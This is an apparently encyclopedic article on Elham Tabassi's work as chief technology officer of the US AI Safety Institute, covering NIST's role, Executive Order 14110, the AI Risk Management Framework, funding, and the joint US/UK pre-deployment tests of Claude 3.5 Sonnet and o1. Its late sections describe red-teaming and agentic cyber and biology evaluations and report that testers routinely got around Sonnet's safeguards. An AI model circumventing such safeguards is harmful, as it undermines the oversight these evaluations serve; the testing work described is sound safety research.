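# Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute

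## NIST, Executive Order 14110 and Tabassi's appointment in February 2024

Elham Tabassi is an electrical engineer who worked for more than 25 years at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. On 7 February 2024, Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo named her chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a new body at NIST set up to test advanced AI models and develop guidance on their safety. On the same day, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to President Biden, as the institute's first director. Tabassi was by then NIST's chief AI advisor and was known outside the agency mainly for leading the development of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide that NIST published in January 2023.

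### What NIST can and cannot do

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and the agency took its present name in 1988, according to *NIST*, a reference page from IEEE, the engineers' professional association. Its scientists work on atomic clocks, cybersecurity and nanomaterials, among other subjects. All of this work involves measurement science, the study of how to measure a property validly and repeatably and how to state the uncertainty.

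NIST is a non-regulatory agency. It cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market, and it does not certify AI models as safe. It produces definitions, test methods, reference data and guidelines, which have an effect only when others, such as engineering teams, government buyers or regulators, use them. That effect can still be large. *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Tabassi's testimony to two congressional subcommittees in the autumn of 2023, cites NIST's Text Retrieval Conference, which builds large test collections for search technology. A 2010 NIST study estimated that without the conference, Americans would have spent about 3.5 billion more hours using search engines between 1999 and 2009, though this is the agency's estimate of its own usefulness and deserves some caution.

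Two weeks before her appointment, Frank Bajak of the Associated Press asked Tabassi whether NIST would decide which AI models had to undergo government red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. She said it would not. NIST's job, she explained, was to advance the measurement science and standards for such work, which would include some evaluations of its own, as it had long done for face recognition. "We are a non-regulatory agency, neutral and objective," she said. NIST can therefore examine an unreleased commercial model on its own authority only if the developer agrees to provide it.

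### From fingerprints to AI risk

Tabassi grew up in Iran and earned her first degree at Sharif University of Technology. She moved to the United States in 1994 for graduate study and started at NIST five years later, according to TIME's 2023 profile and interview, *Elham Tabassi*. Her early projects applied machine learning and computer vision to biometrics, the identification of people by their bodies. NIST had been evaluating automated fingerprint systems since the 1960s and had since added face, iris and voice systems.

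She was the principal architect of NIST Fingerprint Image Quality (NFIQ), her best-known work from those years. Matching software makes more mistakes on smudged or partial prints. NFIQ gives each image a score that predicts how well such software will match it, so an official can retake a bad print while the person is still there. It is now an international standard, and the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security use it. The institute would later face a similar problem with AI models. In both cases, someone has to define "quality" or "safety" and then show that the test score predicts what happens in use.

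Tabassi moved into AI policy in 2018 and 2019, when NIST was setting up a programme on trustworthy AI and held an internal competition to choose its direction. Companies and governments had by then published many statements of ethical principles. Tabassi told TIME that she proposed going "from principles to practice" by working out what the principles required of the people building a system. She won, and led the programme while serving as chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and later as its associate director for emerging technologies. Her Brookings Institution biography also credits her with leading the creation of NIST's AI Innovation Lab in 2018 and describes her as the first federal AI standards coordinator, a post for gathering and sharing what agencies and industry needed from AI standards.

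### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST sought public input through a formal request for information, three workshops and two public drafts. Tabassi told Bajak that more than 240 organisations took part and that NIST received about 660 sets of comments. NIST did the drafting itself. "We never delegate to somebody else," she said of the agency's publications generally.

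The core of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) consists of 72 recommendations under four headings, which NIST calls functions:

- **Govern:** set the policies, roles and lines of responsibility under which an organisation handles AI risk. This function applies at every stage.
- **Map:** establish what a particular system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect, and so identify its risks.
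- **Measure:** assess those risks by testing and other methods.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to treat first and act on them.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that its recommendations are not a checklist or a fixed sequence of steps. By July 2026, the agency was preparing a revised version.

The framework defines risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the magnitude of its consequences. Those consequences can be positive, negative or both, a point NIST took from an international standard. Under this definition, avoiding a doubtful technology is not always the cautious choice, as it would be if risk had only its everyday meaning of something bad that might happen. For example, a hospital deciding whether to let software read chest scans alongside its radiologists has to compare two risks. If it uses the software, a false alarm might lead to a needless biopsy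 for a healthy patient. If it doesn't, a radiologist might miss a tumour that the software would have caught.

The hospital has to make the comparison itself, because NIST deliberately prescribed no risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to meet its objectives. The acceptable level depends on the use and on the law that governs it. Tabassi's usual example was face recognition. An error when someone unlocks a phone is a nuisance, but an error in a police investigation is far more serious, so a single rule would suit neither use. She also told TIME that nobody can build a system with zero risk. Leaving the tolerance open makes the framework adaptable, but it also means that two organisations can follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

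A further weakness of the framework was that it told organisations to measure AI risk when, as NIST acknowledged in the text, there was no consensus on robust ways to do so. Laboratory results might not hold in the field, and developers might not disclose how they had tested their own systems. In June 2023 NIST convened a public working group on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content, to begin work on guidance for checking models before release. About 1,000 people joined it. The White House then gave NIST a much larger assignment.

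### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages and gives tasks to most of the federal government. NIST's tasks concern guidance, tests and standards. The order assigns some to NIST by name and others to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST. The dates below count from the day of signature.

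| Task | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Begin work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | NIST | 27 April 2024 |
| Report on ways to label, detect and trace AI-generated content | Commerce | 26 June 2024 |
| Write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, and another to NIST's framework for secure software development | NIST | 26 July 2024 |
| Launch an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially harmful ones in cybersecurity and biosecurity | NIST | 26 July 2024 |
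| Write guidelines for red-teaming by developers, and help provide testing environments | NIST | 26 July 2024 |
| Plan international work on AI standards | Commerce | 26 July 2024 |
| Write guidelines for judging differential privacy, a provable limit on what shared data can reveal about individuals | NIST | 29 October 2024 |
| Develop tools to help federal agencies manage the risks of their own AI | NIST | 90 days after White House guidance to agencies |

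Biden aimed the red-teaming guidelines especially at "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by making it much easier for a non-expert to produce a biological weapon. In the same order, he told Commerce to require developers of such models to report their red-team results to the government. Until Commerce set its own criteria, this requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Once NIST had issued its guidance, the reported results were to come from tests based on it.

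So a voluntary NIST document would have fed into a compulsory report, but another part of the department was responsible for making the report compulsory. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, released the day the order was signed, assigned the reporting rules to the Bureau of Industry and Security, acting under the Defense Production Act, and gave NIST the technical work. This fits what Tabassi told the Associated Press. The order created obligations for developers, but NIST did not enforce them.

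### How the institute came into being

The name "AI Safety Institute" does not appear in the order. Biden used the order to create other bodies, including a White House AI Council, and told the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an AI safety and security board. Harris (2023) announced the institute two days after the order, on 1 November 2023, in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech at the US embassy in London. She said that she and Biden had established it to "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". The next day she joined Britain's AI Safety Summit, and the British government announced its own institute (UK AISI).

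The institute was nevertheless connected to the order. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), released on the day of the speech, describes the institute's purpose as supporting the responsibilities that the order assigned to the department. Press accounts sometimes confused this connection with legal establishment. FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute's director, CTO*, for example, states that the order established the institute, which the order's text does not support. Commerce set up the institute within NIST, at the President's direction, to carry out work the order had already given the department. The difference matters because neither the order nor an Act of Congress fixed the institute's name or functions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according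 to the statutory notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

*Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), a White House fact sheet that accompanied her speech, described a wide remit for the institute. It was to put the AI RMF into operation by creating guidelines, tools and benchmarks, evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, and write technical guidance for regulators on subjects such as watermarking and algorithmic discrimination. The regulators would make and enforce any rules. Harris argued for a similarly broad idea of safety, which included both AI-assisted bioweapons and the older patient who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Commerce's own release focused more narrowly on evaluating the most advanced models.

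### The appointments of 7 February 2024

Three months after the speech, the institute was still taking shape. The U.S. Department of Commerce's release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, stated both that it "was established" under NIST and that it "will be established" there. The release named only two executives, Kelly and Tabassi, and Raimondo added more in April.

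Kelly, a lawyer by training, came from the White House National Economic Council, where she had helped lead work on financial regulation and technology policy. The Commerce Department called her a "driving force" behind the domestic parts of the order. As director, she was to provide "executive leadership, management, and oversight" and coordinate the institute with other AI work across NIST, the department and the rest of the government.

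Tabassi was to lead the institute's "key technical programs". The department said this meant "shaping efforts", both within the agency and with outside AI specialists, to conduct research, write guidance and test models, including advanced large language models, in order to find and reduce safety risks. On paper, Kelly was to run the institute and handle its dealings with the rest of the government, while Tabassi was responsible for the technical content. However, "shaping efforts" is vague and leaves open how much of the testing Tabassi would direct herself. The department also described these duties on the day of the appointment, so the description is not evidence of what either woman went on to do.

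Tabassi's appointment offered continuity. Raimondo spoke of her expanding her work at NIST, and Laurie Locascio, the agency's director, expected the pair to develop the measurement science that safe AI needed. Tabassi said that people must have a firm understanding of the technology, including its limitations, and that NIST was leading the effort to build the "science, practice, and policy" of safe and trustworthy AI. She described her task as leading the development of "science-based, and empirically backed guidelines and standards". Her mention of policy is a little surprising, since she had just stressed that NIST did not regulate, but guidelines for others to adopt are also a kind of policy.

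Kelly said that the first priority would be the tasks the order had given NIST. Most of the important ones were due on 26 July, five and a half months away. At a conference in December, Tabassi had called the July date "an almost impossible deadline". When Bajak raised the remark, she did not take it back, but added that NIST had faced this kind of challenge before and was not starting from scratch. Her team at the time numbered "more than a dozen". Some members of Congress were already uneasy about how NIST meant to award research money through the institute. The consortium of outside organisations that was to assist it, which included AI companies, also looked likely to draw criticism.

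## February to August 2024: strategy, consortium and division of work

### Who joined the consortium

NIST began recruiting for the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) on 2 November 2023, the day after Harris announced the institute. The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), opened applications to any organisation with expertise, products, data or models to contribute. Applicants sent a letter describing the role they wanted and what they would bring, and NIST promised to accept complete letters on a first come, first served basis. Members then signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that lets a federal laboratory work with outside organisations. NIST used the same text for all members except those legally barred from such agreements, for which it had a separate arrangement. VentureBeat reported a membership fee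 of $1,000 a year.

NIST had received more than 600 letters by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Raimondo announced the first members, more than 200 of them, on 8 February, the day after she named Tabassi chief technology officer. Membership had reached about 270 by early May and more than 280 by June, still less than half the number that had applied. In Washington AI Network's *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi* (2024), Tabassi said the members included all the big names of the industry, along with smaller firms, universities, civil society groups and specialists from fields such as health care and finance.

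NIST asked consortium members for expertise as well as comments on drafts. The fields ranged from red-teaming and data documentation to economic analysis and psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities and traits. Members could also supply models and data, provide computing or other infrastructure, or host visiting researchers and workshops.

Jake Taylor, a long-serving NIST scientist, led the development of the consortium, according to NIST's *Minutes of the Wednesday, February 14, 2024 Webinar Meeting* (2024). The consortium's five working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (including ways to authenticate it), capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, particularly what harm it could help to cause. In *AI Innovation Lab*, a set of slides for an advisory meeting in June, Tabassi (2024)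 presented the groups as a way to carry out the executive order.

It is less clear how much of the writing the members did. In the founding notice, NIST made the consortium "responsible for" a list of tasks that began with developing new guidelines and tools. But Tabassi had told the Associated Press in January that NIST never delegated the drafting of its publications. Kelly's account in June was closer to Tabassi's, saying that the working groups had given invaluable feedback on several of the documents the order required. These accounts suggest that NIST staff wrote the guidance, and that the AI companies it was meant for had some influence over it as reviewers.

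The consortium continued after the institute was renamed. By May 2026, NIST had renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and revised the scope of its research. That month, NIST reopened it to applications and restarted its task group on chemical and biological security (NIST, 2026).

### The $10 million

Tabassi also saw the consortium as a way to make up for a small staff. She told Haddad that her team was limited by the hours in a day and the number of people, of which only the second could change. Public comments and the consortium added outside capacity, but NIST was short of money to hire more staff.

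NIST took the institute's $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year out of the base funds of its main research account, according to NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, June 11, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024). This left less money for other NIST programmes in a year when the account had already fallen by $33 million. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive "up to $10 million" to establish the institute and called the sum a down payment. However, Congress had allowed NIST to spend that amount without adding it to the agency's budget.

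NIST's overall budget fell by nearly 12% that year, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. At a House hearing in May, Locascio said that NIST had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and cut back some programmes, the American Institute of Physics reported (AIP, 2024). In March the Washington Post had described black mould, repeated blackouts, leaks and unreliable internet connections on NIST's campuses, based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees, officials and others, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation. According to NIST's own figures, nearly 78% of its facilities at Gaithersburg, Maryland, measured by floor area, were in poor to critical condition. Problems with the buildings probably affected the testing of language models less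 than laboratory physics, but NIST had to pay for both kinds of work.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, had criticised the lack of funding on the day of Tabassi's appointment. She told VentureBeat that the executive order was an "unfunded mandate" and contrasted it with the $100 million she said Britain had available. She also praised the choice of Tabassi, calling her "one of the most level-headed people I know". By June, Chowdhury was an associate on one of the evaluation programmes in Tabassi's lab. Members of the House Science Committee had objected in December 2023 that NIST was planning a research partnership with the RAND Corporation, a think tank, without having announced a competition for its grants. They also thought that much AI safety research was self-referential and had not had enough expert criticism.

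Some financial relief came in July 2024, when the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government, granted the Commerce Department $10 million (CDO Magazine, *US Commerce Department to Receive $10 Mn from TMF*, 2024). The General Services Administration justified the grant in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) as a way to build a central resource for testing AI that other agencies could use. The grant was as large as the whole sum NIST had moved to the institute, but it was a single payment. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, welcomed it and told FedScoop that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations". She and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had asked for an additional $10 million in the previous budget round but had not received it.

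The administration requested another $41.7 million for 2025 to fund the institute and extend the work under the order. Congress instead carried NIST's reduced budget into that year, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2025).

### Tabassi's views in May 2024

Haddad, founder of the Washington AI Network, a forum for officials and AI specialists, interviewed Tabassi before an audience at an AI exposition in Washington on 7 May. When Haddad asked whether innovation helped with risk management, Tabassi reversed the question, replying, "Risk management is really for innovation, yes." She recalled the AI RMF's broad definition of risk and added that researchers can learn where to work next by carefully measuring a technology's failures.

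Her example was face recognition. In NIST's first series of evaluations, the algorithms failed when a person was not looking directly into the camera. NIST measured the failure, developers reworked their algorithms, and the problem is now solved. It's a good example of what a measurement agency can do without any power to punish, although it doesn't show how much of the improvement would have happened without NIST's tests.

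It is also a favourable case, because a vendor whose software can't recognise a face in profile has a product that works badly and will want to fix it. But an AI model that gives competent help with a biological weapon has done what the user asked, and the developer may lose something by stopping it, for instance if the fix makes the model refuse legitimate biology questions. Measurement is still necessary there, since nobody can reduce a danger they haven't found, but it may not be enough to make a developer act.

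Tabassi said that AI was changing, and people were adopting it, much faster than work on evaluation, standards or policy could follow. Her answer was to work faster, publish imperfect guidance and revise it, since scientists "learn by doing". When Haddad mentioned reports that AI models were hallucinating less (producing fewer confident falsehoods), Tabassi said she would be glad if that were true, but NIST had not yet tested it and she wanted real data before discussing it.

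Tabassi argued that legislators require AI to be "safe" or "non-discriminatory" without explaining what those words mean or how to test for them. Without technical standards, judges would have to settle the meaning case by case, which she wanted to avoid. She hoped for a single set of compatible standards across borders. Standards can specify how to measure an error rate, but the highest rate that society should accept is a political question, and NIST had declined to set such a tolerance in the AI RMF.

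Tabassi also wanted developers to build safety in from the start. She compared AI with the three-pin electrical plug, which people developed over time, perhaps after some fires. She thought a good design makes the right thing easy to do, makes the wrong thing difficult, and lets people recover easily from a mistake.

She was also clear about the limits of NIST's role as a non-regulatory agency. When an audience member asked about foreign governments spreading AI-made images before the presidential election, she replied that disinformation was several steps away from NIST's work. NIST was studying ways to record the origin of content and any changes made to it. She said this information could help people judge a picture but could not by itself make the picture trustworthy. On election security, she pointed to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

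### The strategic vision of 21 May 2024

Two weeks later, as governments gathered for an AI summit in Seoul, Raimondo released the institute's strategic vision. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, it rests on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The obstacles were largely the ones Tabassi had been describing. Frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, lacked standard metrics, methods for testing and validating models were underdeveloped, and countries coordinated too little on safety, both internally in the United States and with each other.

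The institute set itself three goals. It would advance the science of AI safety; work out, demonstrate and spread good safety practices; and support the institutions and communities working on the subject. Kelly described the planned work in more detail at the June advisory meeting, and her plan fits the goals fairly closely:

- For the science, the institute would build a new government capability to test frontier models directly, starting with capabilities that could threaten national security. It would also do research on new safeguards and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.
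- For the practices, it would write guidance on how to test models, how to reduce the risks that tests revealed and how to detect synthetic content. It would also tell developers, before they released a model, where they might need stronger protections.
- For the institutions, it would encourage independent evaluators to use its guidance, draw on the consortium and connect its work with that of similar bodies abroad. It planned to host their first meeting in San Francisco that autumn.

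Kelly summed up the reasoning by saying that safety produces trust, trust produces adoption, and adoption speeds up innovation. This was close to Tabassi's argument that risk management serves innovation, and it was politically useful when opponents of regulation treated safety and progress as conflicting goals. But it is doubtful that adoption depended on trust in this way. Tabassi had said in May that the pace of adoption was unprecedented, so people were evidently not waiting for a government test. The claim may still hold for some users, since safety might matter more to a hospital or a bank than to someone trying out a chatbot, and a serious accident could quickly destroy trust.

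The plan was ambitious for an institute with $10 million of redirected money. Testing frontier models requires people whom AI companies also want to hire, and the models change every few months. The plan made more sense if others did much of the work, which is presumably why it gave such a large role to independent evaluators, consortium members and foreign institutes.

### Who did what

By then Raimondo had filled most of the institute's senior posts. In April she named five more people. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes their duties. The most important appointment for Tabassi's role was Paul Christiano's as head of AI safety. Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's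 judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and launched an early project to test frontier models from outside the companies that made them.

Christiano was to "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", concentrating on capabilities of concern for national security. He would also contribute guidance on how to run such tests and reduce the risks they uncovered. Tabassi's job description from February had also covered testing and guidance, and the department did not explain how the two jobs fitted together or whether Christiano would report to her. His job description was much more specific than hers and gave him the hands-on work of frontier testing.

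The other four had less technical jobs. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was to shape the institute's strategy and present it to the public. Mara Quintero Campbell became acting chief operating officer and chief of staff. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, would advise the institute and lead its work with civil society. Mark Latonero, who had worked on the AI RMF at NIST, took charge of international engagement.

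The division of work was easier to see on 11 June, when Tabassi and Kelly shared a session before the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a panel of outside experts that advises NIST. Tabassi, speaking as NIST's chief AI advisor, presented the AI Innovation Lab (NAIIL), the consortium and the order's deadlines. Kelly presented the institute, including its plan to test frontier models. Tabassi was still the institute's chief technology officer, so she may also have had a part in the testing.

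The lab belonged to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. In a September fact sheet, NIST (2024) listed the lab's work as the AI RMF and the resources built around it, AI standards, and evaluation methods. The lab also ran two new testing programmes. In Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), developers could submit systems intended for any sector or task. NIST planned to examine them at three levels, by testing the model, red-teaming it and studying its use in the field.

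In the other programme, the NIST GenAI Challenge, some teams submitted software that wrote convincing text, and others submitted software that tried to tell such text from human writing. NIST hoped to improve both kinds of software by running the best of each against the other. According to Tabassi's slides, Reva Schwartz led ARIA and Yooyoung Lee led the challenge.

Locascio (2024), in *Intersections of AI Work at NIST*, later presented the lab and the institute as two of three "pillars" of NIST's AI work, the third being the use of AI in NIST's own measurements. The lab provided a general foundation for evaluating AI, while the institute dealt with the risks of the most advanced systems. In practice their work overlapped, since both worked on evaluation and guidance, and Kelly expected them to jointly produce guidance on detecting synthetic content. NIST also intended the GenAI Challenge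 to inform the institute's work, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*. Tabassi held a post in each unit, so she was well placed to connect them.

### The guidance NIST published by July 2024

On 29 April, NIST published four drafts for public comment, covering generative AI risks, secure software development, synthetic content and international work on standards. The draft on generative AI described 12 risks, including hallucination and threats to privacy, and offered developers about 400 ways to manage them, according to CIO Dive. NIST had drawn on its public working group on generative AI, which by then had about 2,500 members. Tabassi told Haddad that all four documents were on track for the end of July.

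On 26 July, the day of the deadline, NIST released final versions of three of the April drafts, together with a software package and a new draft from the institute. Locascio later counted these as the five products that NIST had delivered under the order. She credited them to the lab and the institute jointly, so separating the two units' contributions requires other evidence.

| Product | Purpose | Unit responsible |
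|---|---|---|
| Generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1) | Companion to the AI RMF on the risks of generative AI | Probably the AI Innovation Lab, which listed it among its resources |
| Secure development guide (NIST SP 800-218A) | Reducing threats to AI training data | NIST; unit unclear |
| Plan for global engagement on AI standards (NIST AI 100-5) | International cooperation on standards | Probably the AI Innovation Lab, which handled AI standards |
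| Dioptra, open-source software | Testing how AI models respond to attacks | NIST; unit unclear |
| Draft guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models (NIST AI 800-1) | Helping developers manage the risk that people will use their models to cause harm | The institute |

The misuse guidance is the item most clearly attributed to the institute. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* identifies draft guidance from the institute that the department was releasing for the first time, and Tech Monitor likewise separated the institute's draft from NIST's software and three final documents. It is less clear whether Dioptra should be attributed to the institute. Tabassi included its release among the milestones in her June slides, but NIST had been testing the software since at least February, and her list also covered events that belonged to NIST as a whole.

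The report on synthetic content took longer. The institute published it on 20 November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *AI Safety Institute publishes NIST AI 100-4 on Transparency and Synthetic Content* (2024). The report surveyed voluntary methods for tracing where content came from, watermarking it and detecting whether AI had made it.

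## August to December 2024: company agreements and joint model tests

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test their models. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

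In *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Jackson (2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST did not say how long before a release the companies had to provide a model, and it mentioned no power to delay a release if a test went badly. Kelly called the agreements "just the start", and NIST said they built on the executive order and on voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to the Biden administration.

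The political timing may have helped bring about the agreements. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that the companies faced regulatory scrutiny and that California's legislators might vote that week on a broad AI bill. This gave the companies a reason to show that voluntary testing can work, though this is a guess about their motives.

### Testing duties in the October memorandum

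Unlike the executive order, President Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October named the institute and gave it a list of duties. A senior official called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the institute, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

In the memorandum, the White House (2024) made the institute the government's main contact for AI developers on voluntary safety testing. It also told the institute to:

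- try to test at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days (by 22 April 2025), for the ability to aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously without human direction, or automate the building of other models with such abilities;
- share the results with the developer and the President's national security adviser before release, along with any fixes it thought appropriate;
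- issue guidance for developers on testing and managing these risks, and develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities such as mathematics and coding, also within 180 days;
- report to the President within 270 days, and every year after that, on what the tests had found and whether the methods were good enough.

The institute's tests were to be unclassified. The National Security Agency would develop the ability to run classified tests of cyber risks, and the Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risks. Any agency that tested AI systems for safety had to send its results to the institute within 30 days. In November, NIST announced a taskforce of partners from across the government to work on national security testing. Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders* described the taskforce as a way to implement the memorandum.

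In his memorandum of 24 October, Biden ordered the institute to test two models, "subject to private sector cooperation", but he did not order any developer to provide one. The institute had already tested its first model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October.

### What the two institutes did together

The institute published its evaluation of Sonnet on 19 November and its evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, both with UK AISI. The two institutes called each a joint evaluation, but NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the work as "separate but complementary tests". Each institute chose its own tasks, ran them itself and reported its own scores, though they consulted each other on methods and on how to interpret the findings. US AISI ran its tests on a version of Inspect, an evaluation platform that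 UK AISI had made public in May, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

Both institutes tested the model during what NIST called a limited period of access before release. NIST did not say how long the period was. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on separate practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They then corrected the instructions or the software and ran the full tests. In many of the tests, the testers ran the model as an agent, meaning it could use software tools to work through a task in steps. Their program sent the model a description of the task, carried out the command the model proposed, added the result to the record and prompted it for the next command.

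The institutes ran the same tests on models already available to the public, to see how much each new release added. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its June version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, although they left o1-preview out of some tests. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The institutes warned against treating the results as a ranking, partly because they had tuned the agent software in the Sonnet tests to suit Anthropic's models.

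None of this work can be traced to Tabassi personally. The August announcement quotes only Kelly. NIST's overviews of the two evaluations credit engineers, scientists and subject specialists at both institutes without naming any of them, and the technical reports list the institutes as authors.

### The results for Sonnet and o1

The institutes tested Sonnet in four domains: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. They tested o1 in only the first three. The table gives their main numerical scores, each beside the best score among the comparison models. The o1 figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

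| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity challenges at "apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US AISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
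| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of the scores are the share of tasks or attempts in which the model succeeded, but the machine-learning score measures improvement. US AISI gave the agent a working program, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs, and asked it to make the program more accurate or faster. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means matching the best recorded human result.

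The published biology results came only from US AISI, because UK AISI chose not to publish its own. US AISI used five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, for which PhD-level biologists had provided a human baseline. In the joint technical report on Sonnet, the model was clearly weaker than the experts at planning cloning experiments, correcting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and about as good at reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use analysis software, which the experts could also use.

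o1 performed much like the comparison models in biology. US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the models had been getting some help from the list of options, although many of o1's wrong answers missed by only one. None of these questions tested knowledge of biological weapons. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) stated that US AISI remained uncertain how the model's abilities in biology would translate into real risks.

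UK AISI tested Sonnet on 47 cybersecurity challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. It graded them by the skill they required, defining an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience. Its staff also helped Sonnet with some challenges it had failed, to find out how much help it needed. In one case, Sonnet could not write a working attack even after staff gave it the correct strategy and part of the code.

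Both institutes found that users could routinely get around the version of Sonnet's safeguards they tested, as earlier research had found with other AI systems.

OpenAI had supplied an early version of o1 that often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its output. The testers added simple ways for the agent to recover from these errors, but the errors may still have lowered its scores. In one group of UK AISI's software tasks, where the tools themselves might be broken, o1 succeeded in 24% of its attempts, against 73% for o1-preview, the earlier model it was meant to improve on. The early version's faults are a likely reason for the lower score.

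Other agencies helped US AISI test o1. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the cyber tests and judged how realistic the challenges were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. NIST found that, overall, o1 performed about as well as the comparison models, except that it could solve some additional cryptography challenges.

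### How much 40 challenges can show

That exception came from Cybench, a public set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges that Stanford researchers assembled from four professional-level competitions. Each challenge hides a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the player has to find and exploit a weakness to reach it. US AISI gave every model ten attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one succeeded. An attempt ended when the model submitted the flag or had sent 100 messages.

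Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). US AISI reported that this difference was smaller than the measurement error.

o1 did better, with 18 challenges, or 45%. To express the uncertainty, US AISI treated the 40 challenges as a sample of all those it might have used and calculated the standard error, which indicates how far the score would typically vary from one such sample to another:

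√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.08

The standard error is 8 percentage points. A common rule of thumb is to allow two standard errors on either side, which gives o1 a success rate of about 29% to 61% on challenges of this kind. The upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview, the best comparison models this time, each solved 14, which gives them a range of roughly 20% to 50% by the same calculation.

The two ranges overlap a lot, but there is less doubt about which model was better than the overlap suggests, because all the models attempted the same challenges. o1 solved everything that Sonnet solved, plus four more. If the models were equally good and chance decided which one solved each of those four, the same model would solve all four about one time in eight. So the result is weak evidence that o1 was better.

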